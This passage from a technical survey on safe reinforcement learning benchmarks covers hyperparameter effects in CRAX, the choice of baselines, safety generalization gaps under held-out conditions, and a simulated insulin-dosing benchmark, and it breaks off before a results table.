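CRAX's default is 0.3, taken from an earlier simulator, Brax, where it suited robots that run without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues varied this and other settings one at a time, on three tasks at the easiest level, with 300 million steps and three training runs per setting. They also varied the entropy coefficient, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random and so makes it explore more. The table gives reward, then cost, on Point Push, where the cost limit is 25.

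| Method | Default settings | Clip lowered to 0.2 | Clip lowered to 0.1 | Entropy raised from 0.005 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 81.2 / 24.9 | 70.1 / 25.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, damped | 31.4 / 25.2 | 75.3 / 24.9 | 81.4 / 25.1 | 69.7 / 24.9 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 66.7 / 25.4 | 82.1 / 25.9 | 74.5 / 25.7 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 / 24.2 | does not clip | does not clip | 29.3 / 24.8 |

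FOCOPS is clearly best at the default settings. With the clip at 0.1, the other three algorithms earn far more reward than FOCOPS and their costs barely change, so the extra reward does not come from taking more risks. On Reacher Reach, the same change raises P3O's reward from 28.9 to 116.4, just above FOCOPS at 112.9, and brings the other two close to it.

A ranking at default settings reflects both the algorithms and the settings they happened to run with. FOCOPS does not use the clip, so a poor clip value hurt only its competitors. A large part of its lead on Point Push came from this setting, which is unrelated to cost, but a reader of the default table would conclude that FOCOPS handles the cost constraint better. CRAX's main results still use a clip value of 0.3, and there FOCOPS earned 64.3 on this task against 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian.

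The sweep also doesn't establish the opposite ranking. FOCOPS has its own setting that penalizes large policy changes, and weakening that penalty raised its reward to 71.2 in a separate test with 500 million steps. With three runs per setting, the gap between 71 and 81 is too small to rank the methods. The jump from about 30 to about 81 is much harder to attribute to chance, because it occurred in all three methods.

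Giving every algorithm the same hyperparameter values does not make a comparison fair. *EigenSafe* (2025), which proposes a way to estimate the probability that a system stays safe, uses the same values for all its baselines to be fair to them. But in CRAX, raising the entropy coefficient more than doubled the reward of three methods and cut FOCOPS's reward by two fifths, so any common value favors some algorithms over others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a better rule, that each algorithm should get a comparable opportunity to perform well. Researchers following it should report the range of settings they searched for each algorithm and consider safety as well as reward when choosing among them.

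Advice on tuning safe algorithms usually focuses on the Lagrange multiplier. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that results were highly sensitive to its value. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* gives a similar warning about the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. The learning rate mattered less in CRAX, where PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push stayed between 23.7 and 39.4 when the rate was raised tenfold. A researcher who tuned the multiplier carefully but left the clip at 0.3 would still have had a weak baseline.

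### Comparing CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium

A new simulator might also contain errors, or its physics might differ so much that its results are hard to compare with older work. To check this, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in both suites on Ant Velocity, a task in which a four-legged robot runs forward under a speed limit of 2.62 m/s. A standard robot model and that speed limit define the task almost completely. For each suite, they used its own version of the algorithm (OmniSafe's for Safety-Gymnasium) and did ten training runs of 2 million steps with a cost limit of 25.

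PPO-Lagrangian ended at a reward close to 3,000 in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with costs that oscillated around 25. It reached its plateau after about 1 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and it exceeded the cost limit by less in CRAX on the way. Tomilin and colleagues did not try to remove every difference between the two. The physics engines resolve contacts differently, and the programs differ in network size and in how they keep actions within range. If the comparison had stopped at 1 million steps, a reader might have concluded that CRAX used a better algorithm, although both used the same one.

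The agreement is reassuring about this task, but it covers only one algorithm, so it can't show whether two algorithms would rank in the same order in both suites.

No such check is possible for the navigation tasks because CRAX deliberately made them harder. Point Goal and Point Push have more goals and denser hazards, inside a walled arena. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, every step inside a hazard costs 1, while in CRAX the cost of a round hazard grows as the robot moves toward its center. An episode of Point Push lasts 2,000 steps, so the usual cost limit of 25 covers twice as many steps as in Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian's reward of 34.3 on CRAX's Point Goal therefore isn't comparable to a published return of about 19 from Safety-Gymnasium, even though the limit is 25 in both.

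### Which baselines a benchmark needs

Showing that a new method is safer than unconstrained PPO proves very little, because PPO isn't designed to be safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a wider set of baselines, which includes PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, a shield (a component that blocks unsafe actions at run time) and a rule-based controller. These four baselines cover the main questions about a safe learning algorithm.

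An unconstrained method is a useful reference for cost and reward only if it is well tuned. On the second level of Point Goal, PPO, which is unconstrained, earned a reward of 30.0 at a cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS, which is constrained, earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. The best unconstrained policy can't earn less reward than the best constrained one, so PPO must have been far from optimal. Its reward on this task therefore can't be used to measure how much reward is lost by satisfying the constraint.

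*A fixed cost penalty* shows whether adjusting the penalty during training helps. On the first two levels of Point Circle, PPOCost, with a fixed weight of 1, earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian at less than half the cost. On Point Push, the same weight left it with a cost of 150.8, six times the limit. A fair version of this baseline would choose the weight separately for each task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by an explicit rule, so nobody can quietly pick a weak value for a competing method. It tests eight penalty weights on training tasks and discards the high values at which average return falls to 75% or less of the return without a penalty. From the remaining weights whose return is not clearly lower than with no penalty, it takes the one with the fewest violations. The highest weight that survived the first step was 1 in a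 simple grid world and 30 in a navigation task, so no single weight would have suited both.

*A well-tuned Lagrangian method* is the standard to beat, and the clip results show how easily an untuned one flatters the alternatives.

*A hand-written rule* shows whether the task needs learning. For Point Goal, a few lines of code could drive the agent toward the goal and steer it around any hazard that the sensors detect within a certain distance. None of the eight methods in CRAX's main comparison is a hand-written rule. If such a rule stayed within the limit and reached as many goals as PPO-Lagrangian, the task would be a poor test of the value of safe learning. A hand-written rule is also useful for studying transfer, because its author knows which features of the environment it depends on.

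In some domains, algorithms can be compared with an even stronger reference, the best possible solution. Ramanujam and colleagues built most of SafeOR-Gym from planning problems without randomness, for which commercial optimization software can find the best plan that satisfies every constraint. They could therefore check whether an algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward with a cost below 25. At least one algorithm met both criteria on five of the eight tasks in their main results. None did on the other three, which involve blending materials and scheduling production, although a ranking would still have placed one algorithm first.

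### Checking that a baseline's failure is real

When a baseline does badly, the cause may be the algorithm, the software or how the researchers posed the problem. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) examined these possible causes in its own comparison. Its method trains walking robots with few falls by handing control to a separate recovery policy whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its upright pose. The baselines, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, have no recovery policy and must learn from the cost signal to avoid falls.

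Both baselines came from OmniSafe and ran on the same robots with the same rewards, network, optimizer and number of steps. The only difference was that OmniSafe rescaled observations and rewards during training, which Daneshmand and colleagues expected to help the baselines. They posed the safety problem in two ways. In the first, each fall added a cost of 1 and the limit was 0.05 per episode, or one fall in 20 episodes. In the second, each step outside the safe region added a cost of 1 and the limit was 5. The second version gives the algorithm more to learn from, because the robot incurs cost before it falls.

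On HalfCheetah, where balance is easy, both baselines met both limits. The table shows results for the two harder robots, the four-legged Ant and a model of the Unitree Go1. The fall counts for the second version are lower bounds, because those runs did not log each fall.

| Robot | Baseline | Final cost, limit 0.05 per fall | Training falls | Final cost, limit 5 for steps outside | Training falls, at least |
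|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | CPO | 0.103 | 838 | 4.2 | 11,119 |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.326 | 3,586 | 3.5 | 8,384 |
| Go1 | CPO | 0.956 | 37,364 | 5.9 | 66,747 |
| Go1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.377 | 12,859 | 5.1 | 10,208 |

SafeExplorer fell 866 times on Ant and 830 times on Go1. On Go1, both baselines failed under both cost definitions, exceeding both limits and falling at least 12 times as often as SafeExplorer. On Ant, the results depended heavily on the definition. When the cost counted steps outside the region, both baselines stayed within the limit but still fell thousands of times. When it counted falls, CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward. A study using only the region cost would have shown CPO falling at least 12 times as often as SafeExplorer on Ant.

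Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the baselines' poor safety is not a result of tuning. The check supports this only in part, because using the same code and budget does not show whether a solver that misses its limit is unable to meet it or has the wrong settings. The CRAX sweep adds some indirect support, since changing the settings there mostly affected reward and left cost near the limit, but it involved other tasks and did not include CPO.

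The equal budget also omits the falls caused by training the recovery policy that SafeExplorer starts with. Counting them all against a single run reduces SafeExplorer's advantage over plain PPO on Ant from a factor of 43 to a factor of 2.0. That implies roughly 19,000 falls in total, far more than CPO's 838. Reusing one recovery policy would spread these falls over many training runs, so the fair figure depends on how many runs share the policy.

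### The risk of fitting methods to one simulator

If everyone tests on the same eight tasks in a shared simulator, researchers will keep the changes that raise scores there, and some of those changes will exploit quirks of one physics engine or one style of hazard. Tuning on the same tasks used for the final comparison makes this worse. A method could then rise in the rankings for years without getting better at handling constraints elsewhere.

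P3O's results give some reason for concern. It is one of the two strongest methods in CRAX, yet it did not lead on any of SafeOR-Gym's eight main tasks, where TRPO-Lagrangian led on three and FOCOPS on two. The change of domain may be a cause, but SafeOR-Gym uses OmniSafe's version of P3O, which also did badly on navigation. After 10 million steps, that version earned 1.6 on Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal, where TRPO-Lagrangian earned 18.5. Different code, different settings or much longer training could account for much of P3O's success in CRAX.

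Rankings can also change within one suite. In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but struggled to earn reward on robot arms. Hierarchical methods, which correct the policy's proposed actions in a second stage, did well on both reward and safety on the arms but had trouble learning safe behavior on the four-legged Ant.

Researchers usually respond by testing across domains that have little in common. SafeOR-Gym replaces robots with supply chains and power grids. HASARD, an earlier benchmark by Tomilin and others, uses camera images from a first-person shooter game. According to Ji and colleagues, Safe-control-gym lets researchers disturb a robot's inputs, state and inertia. An algorithm that does well in all of these is unlikely to owe its success to one simulator. But the physics, the cost function and often the code all change at once, so if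 the ranking of algorithms reverses, the cause is harder to identify than in a shared simulator. It makes sense to use the shared simulator to find out why one algorithm beats another, and the other domains to see whether the advantage persists.

Testing across domains usually means training a new policy in each one. This shows whether an algorithm works in many domains, but not whether a policy trained in one stays safe in another. Safe-control-gym comes closest to testing that kind of transfer, because a researcher can train a policy with one set of physical properties and test it with another.

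## Held-out conditions and the safety generalization gap

Training a separate policy in each simulator does not show how a single trained policy behaves when its environment changes. A benchmark that tests this must specify precisely what changes and how far the test conditions are from any seen in training.

### Conditions as contexts

Researchers usually describe such changes with a contextual Markov decision process. It adds a variable called the context to an ordinary Markov decision process, and the context sets everything that differs between environments, such as a robot's mass or a patient's sensitivity to insulin. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) defines a contextual Markov decision process as a function that takes a context and returns a complete Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot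 Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2023) organizes research on zero-shot generalization around the same idea.

One value of the context is one condition, and a distribution over contexts is a population. Let $x$ stand for the context, since $c$ already stands for cost. In a safety test the context can also affect the cost, so each $x$ gives a constrained Markov decision process in which policy $\pi$ has an expected episode cost $J_C(\pi,x)$. Its cost over a population $P$ is the average

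$$J_C(\pi;P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[J_C(\pi,x)\big].$$

CMDP can stand for either "contextual Markov decision process" or "constrained Markov decision process", so readers of papers on safe transfer have to check which one applies.

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, carefully separate training and test contexts in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the score is lap time rather than safety. They ranked about 500 car models by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive train and similar features were, trained on the most typical 80% and kept the rest for testing. They picked the best version of each policy by its results on three training settings. If they had used lap times on the test cars instead, those cars would no longer have been held out.

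### How far a test lies from training

A held-out condition can still be very close to the training conditions. The table separates four kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Training conditions | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| New draws | Random hazard layouts | More layouts from the same generator |
| Interpolation | 64 fixed speed limits | Other speed limits in the same range |
| Extrapolation | Car mass and engine power at 75–125% of their defaults | The same settings at 50–150% |
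| Structural change | One version of a game's physics | The physics after an update |

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Charles Packer and colleagues distinguished interpolation from extrapolation by testing agents inside and outside the range of simulator parameters covered in training. New samples from the training distribution, such as Safety Gym's newly generated layouts, are usually the easiest test.

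Interpolation can be almost as easy. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to a chessboard on which an agent trained with goals on the black squares may reach a goal on a white square by blending what it learned for the neighboring ones. The speed limits in the table come from *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, which uses 64 values between 0.5 and 2 times the default limit for training and 30 others for testing. For the four-legged Ant, whose default limit is 2.62 m/s, neighboring training values are on average about 0.06 m/s apart. A policy that obeys the limits on both sides of such a small interval will probably obey one in the middle.

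Chapman and colleagues point out that generalizing from a few contexts is impossible without some knowledge of how the environment depends on the context. They assume that rewards and movements vary smoothly with the context, train in a single one, and use derivatives to extrapolate to nearby ones. They prove that the error in the estimated values grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context. Safety costs often violate the smoothness assumption. If a cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a robot's head touches the ceiling, lowering the ceiling by a centimeter can make a policy that had no cost incur it at every step.

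When a test varies several parameters, their combination also matters. Grooten and colleagues trained on a square range of mass and power settings that covers a quarter of the test range. Rapid Motor Adaptation, an earlier method, performed worst on light cars with powerful engines, which lie in one corner of the test range. A test that varied mass and power one at a time would have missed this corner.

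A structural change may not correspond to any parameter that the researchers vary. When Gran Turismo's developers altered the game's physics, Grooten and colleagues tested their old policies on the new version without knowing what had changed. They therefore could not have given the change to the policy as a context or measured how far it was from the training conditions. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real machine involves the same difficulty.

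### What the policy knows about its condition

Some policies receive the context as an input, such as a number for the floor's friction, while others must infer it from what happens when they act. Chapman and colleagues assume an observed context. Grooten and colleagues train with the context available and hide it at test time. Their method, SPARC, estimates a car's properties from the last 50 steps of driving.

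Observing the context doesn't guarantee better transfer. On the Grand Valley track, a policy that received the car's exact specifications completed laps with every training car but only 91% of the held-out ones. SPARC completed laps with 98% of the held-out cars, and a policy with neither specifications nor history did so with 95%. A likely reason is that the network never learned to use the specifications of unusual cars. On the much longer Nürburgring, though, the policy with the specifications did about as well as SPARC.

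When the context is hidden, a policy may be unable to avoid safety violations without giving up reward. A robot that doesn't know the speed limit, for example, must either exceed it once to find out what it is or stay slow and get less reward. A fair comparison therefore gives every policy the same information about the context.

Tests also differ in how much learning they allow. A zero-shot evaluation freezes the policy before it enters the test condition. An adaptation test lets the policy keep learning there, so its score depends on how much experience it gets. A policy with memory is harder to classify, because its behavior changes with experience even though its weights stay fixed.

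### Safe in-context learning

In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on many tasks and gives it the record of its earlier episodes as input, so that it can improve on a new task without changing its weights. Moeini and colleagues added a safety constraint to this setup. In their simplest environment, an agent moves through a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. It observes only its own position, receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. The agent has 50 episodes of at most 30 steps each in the same grid, and its memory holds all of them.

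Moeini and colleagues' training method, SCARED, gives the agent a cost budget for each episode and tells it how much remains. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes only the episodes that exceed the budget, and the worst episode determines how the multiplier changes. Penalizing all episodes together would make the agent too cautious in those that are already safe. They prove that if these updates converge, the resulting policy solves the constrained problem. But the updates run on training tasks, so the proof gives no guarantee for new ones.

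The test moves goals and obstacles from the center, where the agent starts, toward the edge. The probability of placing an object in a cell at distance $d$ from the center is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing. Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap between the two distributions approaches zero as $\alpha$ approaches infinity. Their experiments use $\alpha=0.5$, which puts a goal within about three cells of the center roughly 70% of the time in training and 23% of the time in testing. Training would rarely produce a layout crowded toward the edge, but it could place a goal or an obstacle at any position in such a layout. The shift is therefore milder than their term "extrapolation" suggests.

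Moeini and colleagues also tested two running robots on held-out speed limits inside the training range. In all environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes. The main competitor, safe algorithm distillation (Safe AD), trains a network to imitate the recorded learning progress of PPO-Lagrangian. It showed the same pattern more weakly in the grid world. In continuous navigation its return improved but its cost did not fall, and on Ant, one of the two running robots, its cost rose while its return fell. A method can therefore fail even when the test conditions lie within the training range. Moeini and colleagues report costs only on test tasks, so their results cannot show how much safety SCARED lost between training and testing.

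The 2026 distillation paper, a follow-up by four of the same researchers, tries to repair Safe AD. It replaces the PPO-Lagrangian records with those of a teacher that searches for the hidden goal or speed limit while its budget allows and then exploits what it has found. It also adds a multiplier that works after training, which ordinary Lagrangian methods lack. The method, A-Lag, predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action $a$ and changes the action's probability to

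$$\pi_\lambda(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero and updates after each episode by the usual Lagrangian rule, so the policy becomes more cautious if episodes in a new condition exceed their budget. The table compares Safe AD and A-Lag, both trained on the new teacher's records, on the test tasks. A violation is an episode that exceeds its budget.

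| Environment | Final return, Safe AD / A-Lag | Average cost, Safe AD / A-Lag | Violations, Safe AD / A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.894 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 18.0% |
| Point Goal | 0.173 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 9.69 | 13.9% / 13.7% |
| Car Goal | 0.489 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 11.80 | 20.7% / 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 / 218.5 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 15.8% |
| Ant | 350.9 / 286.4 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 18.4% |

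A-Lag has the lower average cost everywhere, but on HalfCheetah it exceeds its budget more often. On Ant, the same network had an average cost of 3.54 with the multiplier $\lambda$ held at zero. Using the multiplier raised that average, so it can't explain why A-Lag's cost is lower, but it did reduce violations from 21.0% to 18.4%.

These averages cover all the episodes of a test, so they combine the policy's first encounter with a new condition and its behavior after adapting. A-Lag's violation rate drops after the first episode in every environment. Where the first mistake could injure someone, violations in the first episode should be reported separately.

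### Measuring the gap

For one frozen policy, the safety generalization gap is its cost under the test population minus its cost under the training population:

$$G(\pi)=J_C(\pi;P_{\text{test}})-J_C(\pi;P_{\text{train}}).$$

A positive gap means the policy became less safe. Any of the other safety measures, such as violation probability or tail cost, can replace average cost if used on both sides. The gap alone doesn't show whether the policy is safe, as these invented policies with a cost limit of 25 illustrate.

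| Policy | Training cost | Test cost | Gap | Within the limit in testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious in training | 5 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Just under the limit in training | 24 | 27 | 3 | No |
| Unsafe everywhere | 60 | 60 | 0 | No |
| Easier test conditions | 30 | 22 | −8 | Yes |

The cautious policy has the largest gap and the lowest test cost. A ranking by gap alone would put it last, behind a policy whose cost is more than twice the limit in every condition. The test cost shows whether a policy is safe enough under the new conditions, while the gap shows how inaccurate its training score would have been as an estimate of that cost.

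An average over test conditions can also hide failures. If a policy has a cost of 10 in nine conditions and 110 in the tenth, its average is 20 and it passes. Its cost in each condition, $J_C(\pi,x)$, shows that one robot or patient in ten would face more than four times the permitted cost.

### A control without any shift

The log of the last training episodes can give the wrong training cost for the formula, because a policy's cost can differ from the logged cost even under the same conditions. Ramanujam and colleagues found many such differences in SafeOR-Gym, their suite of planning problems, when they compared each algorithm's average in the final round of training with ten evaluation episodes afterwards. They describe no change of conditions between training and evaluation, and seven of the eight environments in their main results contain no randomness.

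A gap counted as significant only if it exceeded both 100 units and 30%. Even so, 10 of the 64 combinations of environment and algorithm had a significant gap in cost, spread over six of the eight environments. P3O accounted for four of them and FOCOPS for three. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had none in these environments, but each had one in an additional task, scheduling production at an air separation plant. The threshold misses some gaps that would matter for safety. A policy whose cost rose from 20 in training to 110 in evaluation would not count, although its evaluation cost would be more than four times the limit of 25.

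Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that algorithms that learn from stored experience may misjudge the current policy's cost because older policies produced some of the data. For P3O, they blame a penalty that adapts late or unstably. Two ordinary causes are also possible. The policy may still have been changing during the final round, so the logged data would come from slightly different policies than the one evaluated. Many programs also choose actions partly at random during training but take the most likely action in evaluation, which can raise or lower the cost.

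Researchers can rule these causes out by freezing the policy and running it again in its training conditions, with the same rule for choosing actions and the same number of episodes as in the test. They then take $J_C(\pi;P_{\text{train}})$ from this run instead of the log. Suppose the cost is 20 in the log, 32 in the new run and 35 in the test. The gap is 15 when measured from the log but only 3 when measured from the new run, and a difference that small could be sampling error.

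### Transfer loss and difficulty

Even a carefully measured gap has two possible explanations. The policy may have learned habits that suit only its training conditions, or the test conditions may be harder for any policy. A reference policy helps to separate them. It comes from the same algorithm, with the same training budget and cost limit, but it trains directly in the test conditions. Call it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Adding and subtracting its test cost splits the gap in two:

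$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{J_C(\pi;P_{\text{test}})-J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}};P_{\text{test}})}_{\text{transfer loss}}+\underbrace{J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}};P_{\text{test}})-J_C(\pi;P_{\text{train}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}.$$

Suppose a policy has a training cost of 20 and a test cost of 40, and the reference policy has a cost of 30 in the test conditions. The gap is 20, of which 40 − 30 = 10 is transfer loss and 30 − 20 = 10 is difficulty. If the limit is 25, both policies fail in the test conditions. More varied training might remove the transfer loss, but the cost would still be 30, which is above the limit. The researcher would need an algorithm that can meet the limit in the test conditions, or would have to conclude that it cannot be met there.

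The reference policy trains on the held-out conditions, so it can be used only for comparison and must not influence the choice of the policy under test. It also takes a lot of compute. Training one reference for each of the 30 test layouts in the follow-up's Point Goal task, with three runs each, would add 90 runs.

Harder conditions often lower the return instead of raising the cost, because constrained algorithms push the cost toward its limit wherever they train. Suppose the original policy and the reference policy both reach a cost of 24 in their own training conditions, but the original earns a return of 19 and the reference only 12. Under the formula, the difference in difficulty is zero, although safe behavior clearly earns less in the test conditions. If the original policy has a test cost of 40, the whole gap of 16 counts as transfer loss. A table with both returns would show that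 the test task is harder.

Measured transfer loss also depends on what the reference policy knows about the test condition. A reference trained under a single speed limit can learn that limit during training. A reference trained across all the test limits, without being told which one applies, has to infer the limit in each episode and may perform worse as a result. The second reference is a fairer comparison for a policy that also has to work without knowing the limit. Comparing that policy with the first reference treats any drop in performance from having to infer the limit as transfer loss, whereas comparing it with the second treats the drop mostly as task difficulty.

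If the algorithm learns badly in the test conditions, the reference policy trained there can perform worse than the transferred policy, making the transfer loss negative. Chapman and colleagues avoid this in their theory by comparing a policy's return in each context with the best return any policy could achieve there, so the loss can't fall below zero. In practice, the best policy is rarely known outside planning problems such as those in SafeOR-Gym.

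Hand-written rules can sometimes provide a reference that needs no training. In the follow-up's grid world, the teacher is a set of such rules for exploring a new layout. It exceeded its budget in about 5% of episodes on the training tasks, while Safe AD, which learned from the teacher's records, did so in 22.9% of episodes on the test tasks. Safe AD may have copied the teacher imperfectly, or it may have failed because the layouts were unfamiliar. The test layouts may also be harder for any agent, since their goals tend to lie farther from the start. The study did not run the teacher on the test layouts, which would have shown how often the rules themselves fail there.

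## Testing insulin policies on patients they were not trained on

A dose of insulin that suits one patient can be dangerous for another, and a program that receives only glucose readings cannot observe most of the differences that matter. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark for this problem. They trained eight constrained algorithms on one simulated patient at a time, froze the policies and tested them on nine other patients of the same age group. With seven of the eight algorithms, the new patients spent less of the day in the healthy glucose range than the training patient had.

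### Why one dose does not suit everyone

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. In type 1 diabetes the body makes none, and in type 2 it makes some but responds weakly to it. Many patients therefore take insulin, both as a slow background supply (*basal* insulin) and as single doses (*boluses*) that cover a meal or correct a high reading. Glucose rises above 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), the threshold for hyperglycemia, when a patient has too little insulin, and falls below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for hypoglycemia, when they have too much. Hypoglycemia is more dangerous in the short term.

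Insulin's delayed effect makes the problem harder. A bolus reaches the blood gradually, so glucose may still be high an hour later. A policy that responds with a second bolus can make glucose severely low once both doses take effect, a mistake known as insulin stacking.

The simulator computes glucose from differential equations based on the UVA/Padova model, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for simulated trials. For type 1 diabetes, and leaving out exercise, the two central equations are

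$$\dot G_p=\mathrm{EGP}+R_a-F-E-k_1G_p+k_2G_t,$$

$$\dot G_t=k_1G_p-k_2G_t-\frac{(V_{m0}+V_{mx}I)\,G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}.$$

$G_p$ is the glucose in the blood plasma, $G_t$ is the glucose in the tissues, and a dot marks a rate of change. The liver adds glucose at the rate EGP, and digested food adds it at the rate $R_a$. The brain and nerves use glucose at the rate $F$, and the kidneys remove it at the rate $E$ when glucose is very high. The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ describe the movement of glucose between plasma and tissues. The final fraction is the tissues' glucose uptake, which increases with the insulin concentration $I$. Other equations model how food moves through the stomach and intestine, and how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood.

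These constants vary from patient to patient. If $V_{mx}$ is twice as large, the same insulin produces twice as much extra uptake, so a dose that brings one patient back into range may push another into hypoglycemia. Body weight also matters, because $R_a$ measures glucose per kilogram. The children in the benchmark weigh between 23.7 and 45.5 kg, so the same meal delivers about 1.9 times as much glucose per kilogram to the lightest child as to the heaviest.

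### The patients and the policy's role

Kwon and colleagues used 30 virtual patients from Simglucose, an open-source diabetes simulator. Ten are children, ten are adolescents and ten are adults, and each appears in three therapy settings.

| Setting | Insulin the body makes | Basal insulin | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with pump | None | From the pump, at a rate based on weight | Carbohydrate absorption doubled, insulin sensitivity cut by 20% |
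| Type 2 with pump | About 25% of normal function | From the pump, at a rate that balances the body's own supply | Insulin resistance factor of 2.5, weight up 15% |
| Type 2 without pump | About 30% of normal function | None | Insulin resistance factor of 2.8, weight up 15% |

The first setting uses faster absorption and lower sensitivity to make control harder. All three settings are built from the same 30 simulated patients, so a child with type 2 diabetes in this benchmark is a modified version of a child with type 1.

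Every five minutes the policy receives 14 numbers. They include a noisy glucose reading and its trend, the bolus insulin and food still taking effect, the time of day, the time since the last meal and the last bolus, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. They don't include the patient's insulin sensitivity, absorption rates or weight. The policy is also a small network without memory, so it cannot use recent experience to work out how strongly a patient responds to insulin. SPARC, the racing method of Grooten and colleagues, does use recent experience to work out what it is controlling.

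The policy recommends a bolus and an amount of carbohydrate to eat, either of which can be zero. Both are fractions of a maximum that the simulator sets for each patient. This scaling and the basal insulin, which is also set separately for each patient, adapt the treatment to a new patient before the policy acts. The test would probably be harder if the policy chose doses in absolute units.

An acceptance model then determines whether the recommendation takes effect. It blocks boluses when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL and meals when it reads 200 or more. It normally requires at least an hour between boluses and between meals, but waives the wait for a recommended meal when glucose is below 70. It allows at most eight boluses and seven recommended meals a day. Random errors of about 10% for food and 1% for insulin change the final amounts. In the main experiments, patients follow every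 recommendation that passes these rules.

The acceptance rules work as a basic safety filter in both training and testing, so no policy in the study can give a bolus to a patient whose glucose reading is already low. A policy can still cause low glucose by recommending too much insulin an hour or two earlier.

### The cost used in training

The algorithms train under a constraint on clinical risk. With $G$ for glucose, $\Delta G$ for its latest change, and $(x)^+$ for $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise, the risk at one step is

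$$\begin{aligned}C_{\text{risk}}={}&w_1\frac{(70-G)^+}{20}+w_2\Big(\frac{(54-G)^+}{20}\Big)^2+w_3\frac{(G-180)^+}{50}+w_4\Big(\frac{(G-250)^+}{50}\Big)^2\\&+w_5\,(G-160)^+(\Delta G)^+ +w_6\,(-\Delta G-2)^+.\end{aligned}$$

The first four terms penalize glucose outside the range of 70 to 180, with an extra squared penalty for severe lows and highs. The fifth applies when glucose is above 160 and rising, and the sixth when glucose is falling quickly. The full cost signal also discourages frequent interventions. The cost limit is 100 per one-day episode, or about 0.35 for each of the day's 288 decisions.

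Most of the reward comes from the same risk formula. A simplified model forecasts the next two hours with and without the recommended action, and the policy is rewarded for the predicted reduction in risk. Reward and cost therefore mostly favor the same behavior. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, by contrast, the shortest route to the goal can pass through a hazard.

### Three clinical measures

For the final scores, Kwon and colleagues use three measures from diabetes care instead of the training cost.

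**Time in Range** is the percentage of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

**The Risk Index** also takes account of how far glucose strays. For a reading $G$, the risk is

$$r=10\,f(G)^2,\qquad f(G)=1.509\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big),$$

and the index is the average of $r$ over all readings. The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and reaches 7.7 at both ends of the healthy range. Below 70 it climbs much faster than above 180. A reading of 54, only 16 below the range, has a risk of 18.5, and on the high side glucose must reach about 232 to match it. Suppose one patient spends a tenth of the day at 45 mg/dL and another spends a tenth of the day at 200. Both lose ten points of Time in Range, but these periods add 2.9 to the first patient's Risk Index and 1.2 to the second's.

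**The coefficient of variation** is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean. A patient with a mean of 120 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 36 mg/dL has a coefficient of 30%. The coefficient measures how stable glucose is, but it isn't enough to measure safety on its own, since a patient whose glucose stayed at 300 mg/dL all week would have a coefficient of zero.

These measures do not depend on the weights $w_1$ to $w_6$, which the benchmark's designers chose. They also avoid a problem with the training cost, which can rise while the patient is in the healthy range. A reading of 170 that is still climbing adds cost through the fifth term but counts fully toward Time in Range. However, the algorithms had to limit the training cost rather than any of these three measures, so a policy could lose Time in Range on a new patient and still have a daily cost under 100.

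### The protocol and the results

For each algorithm, Kwon and colleagues trained a separate policy for every combination of therapy setting and age group, always on that group's patient 01. With three seeds, this gave 27 policies per algorithm. Each trained for 5 million steps in one-day episodes, or about 48 simulated years with a single patient. The simulator generated a new meal schedule for every episode, but the patient's physiology stayed the same. Kwon and colleagues then tested the policies on patients 02 to 10 for seven simulated days, without further training.

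The table averages over therapy settings and age groups. The ± values give the spread across seeds. Higher is better for Time in Range, and lower is better for the Risk Index.

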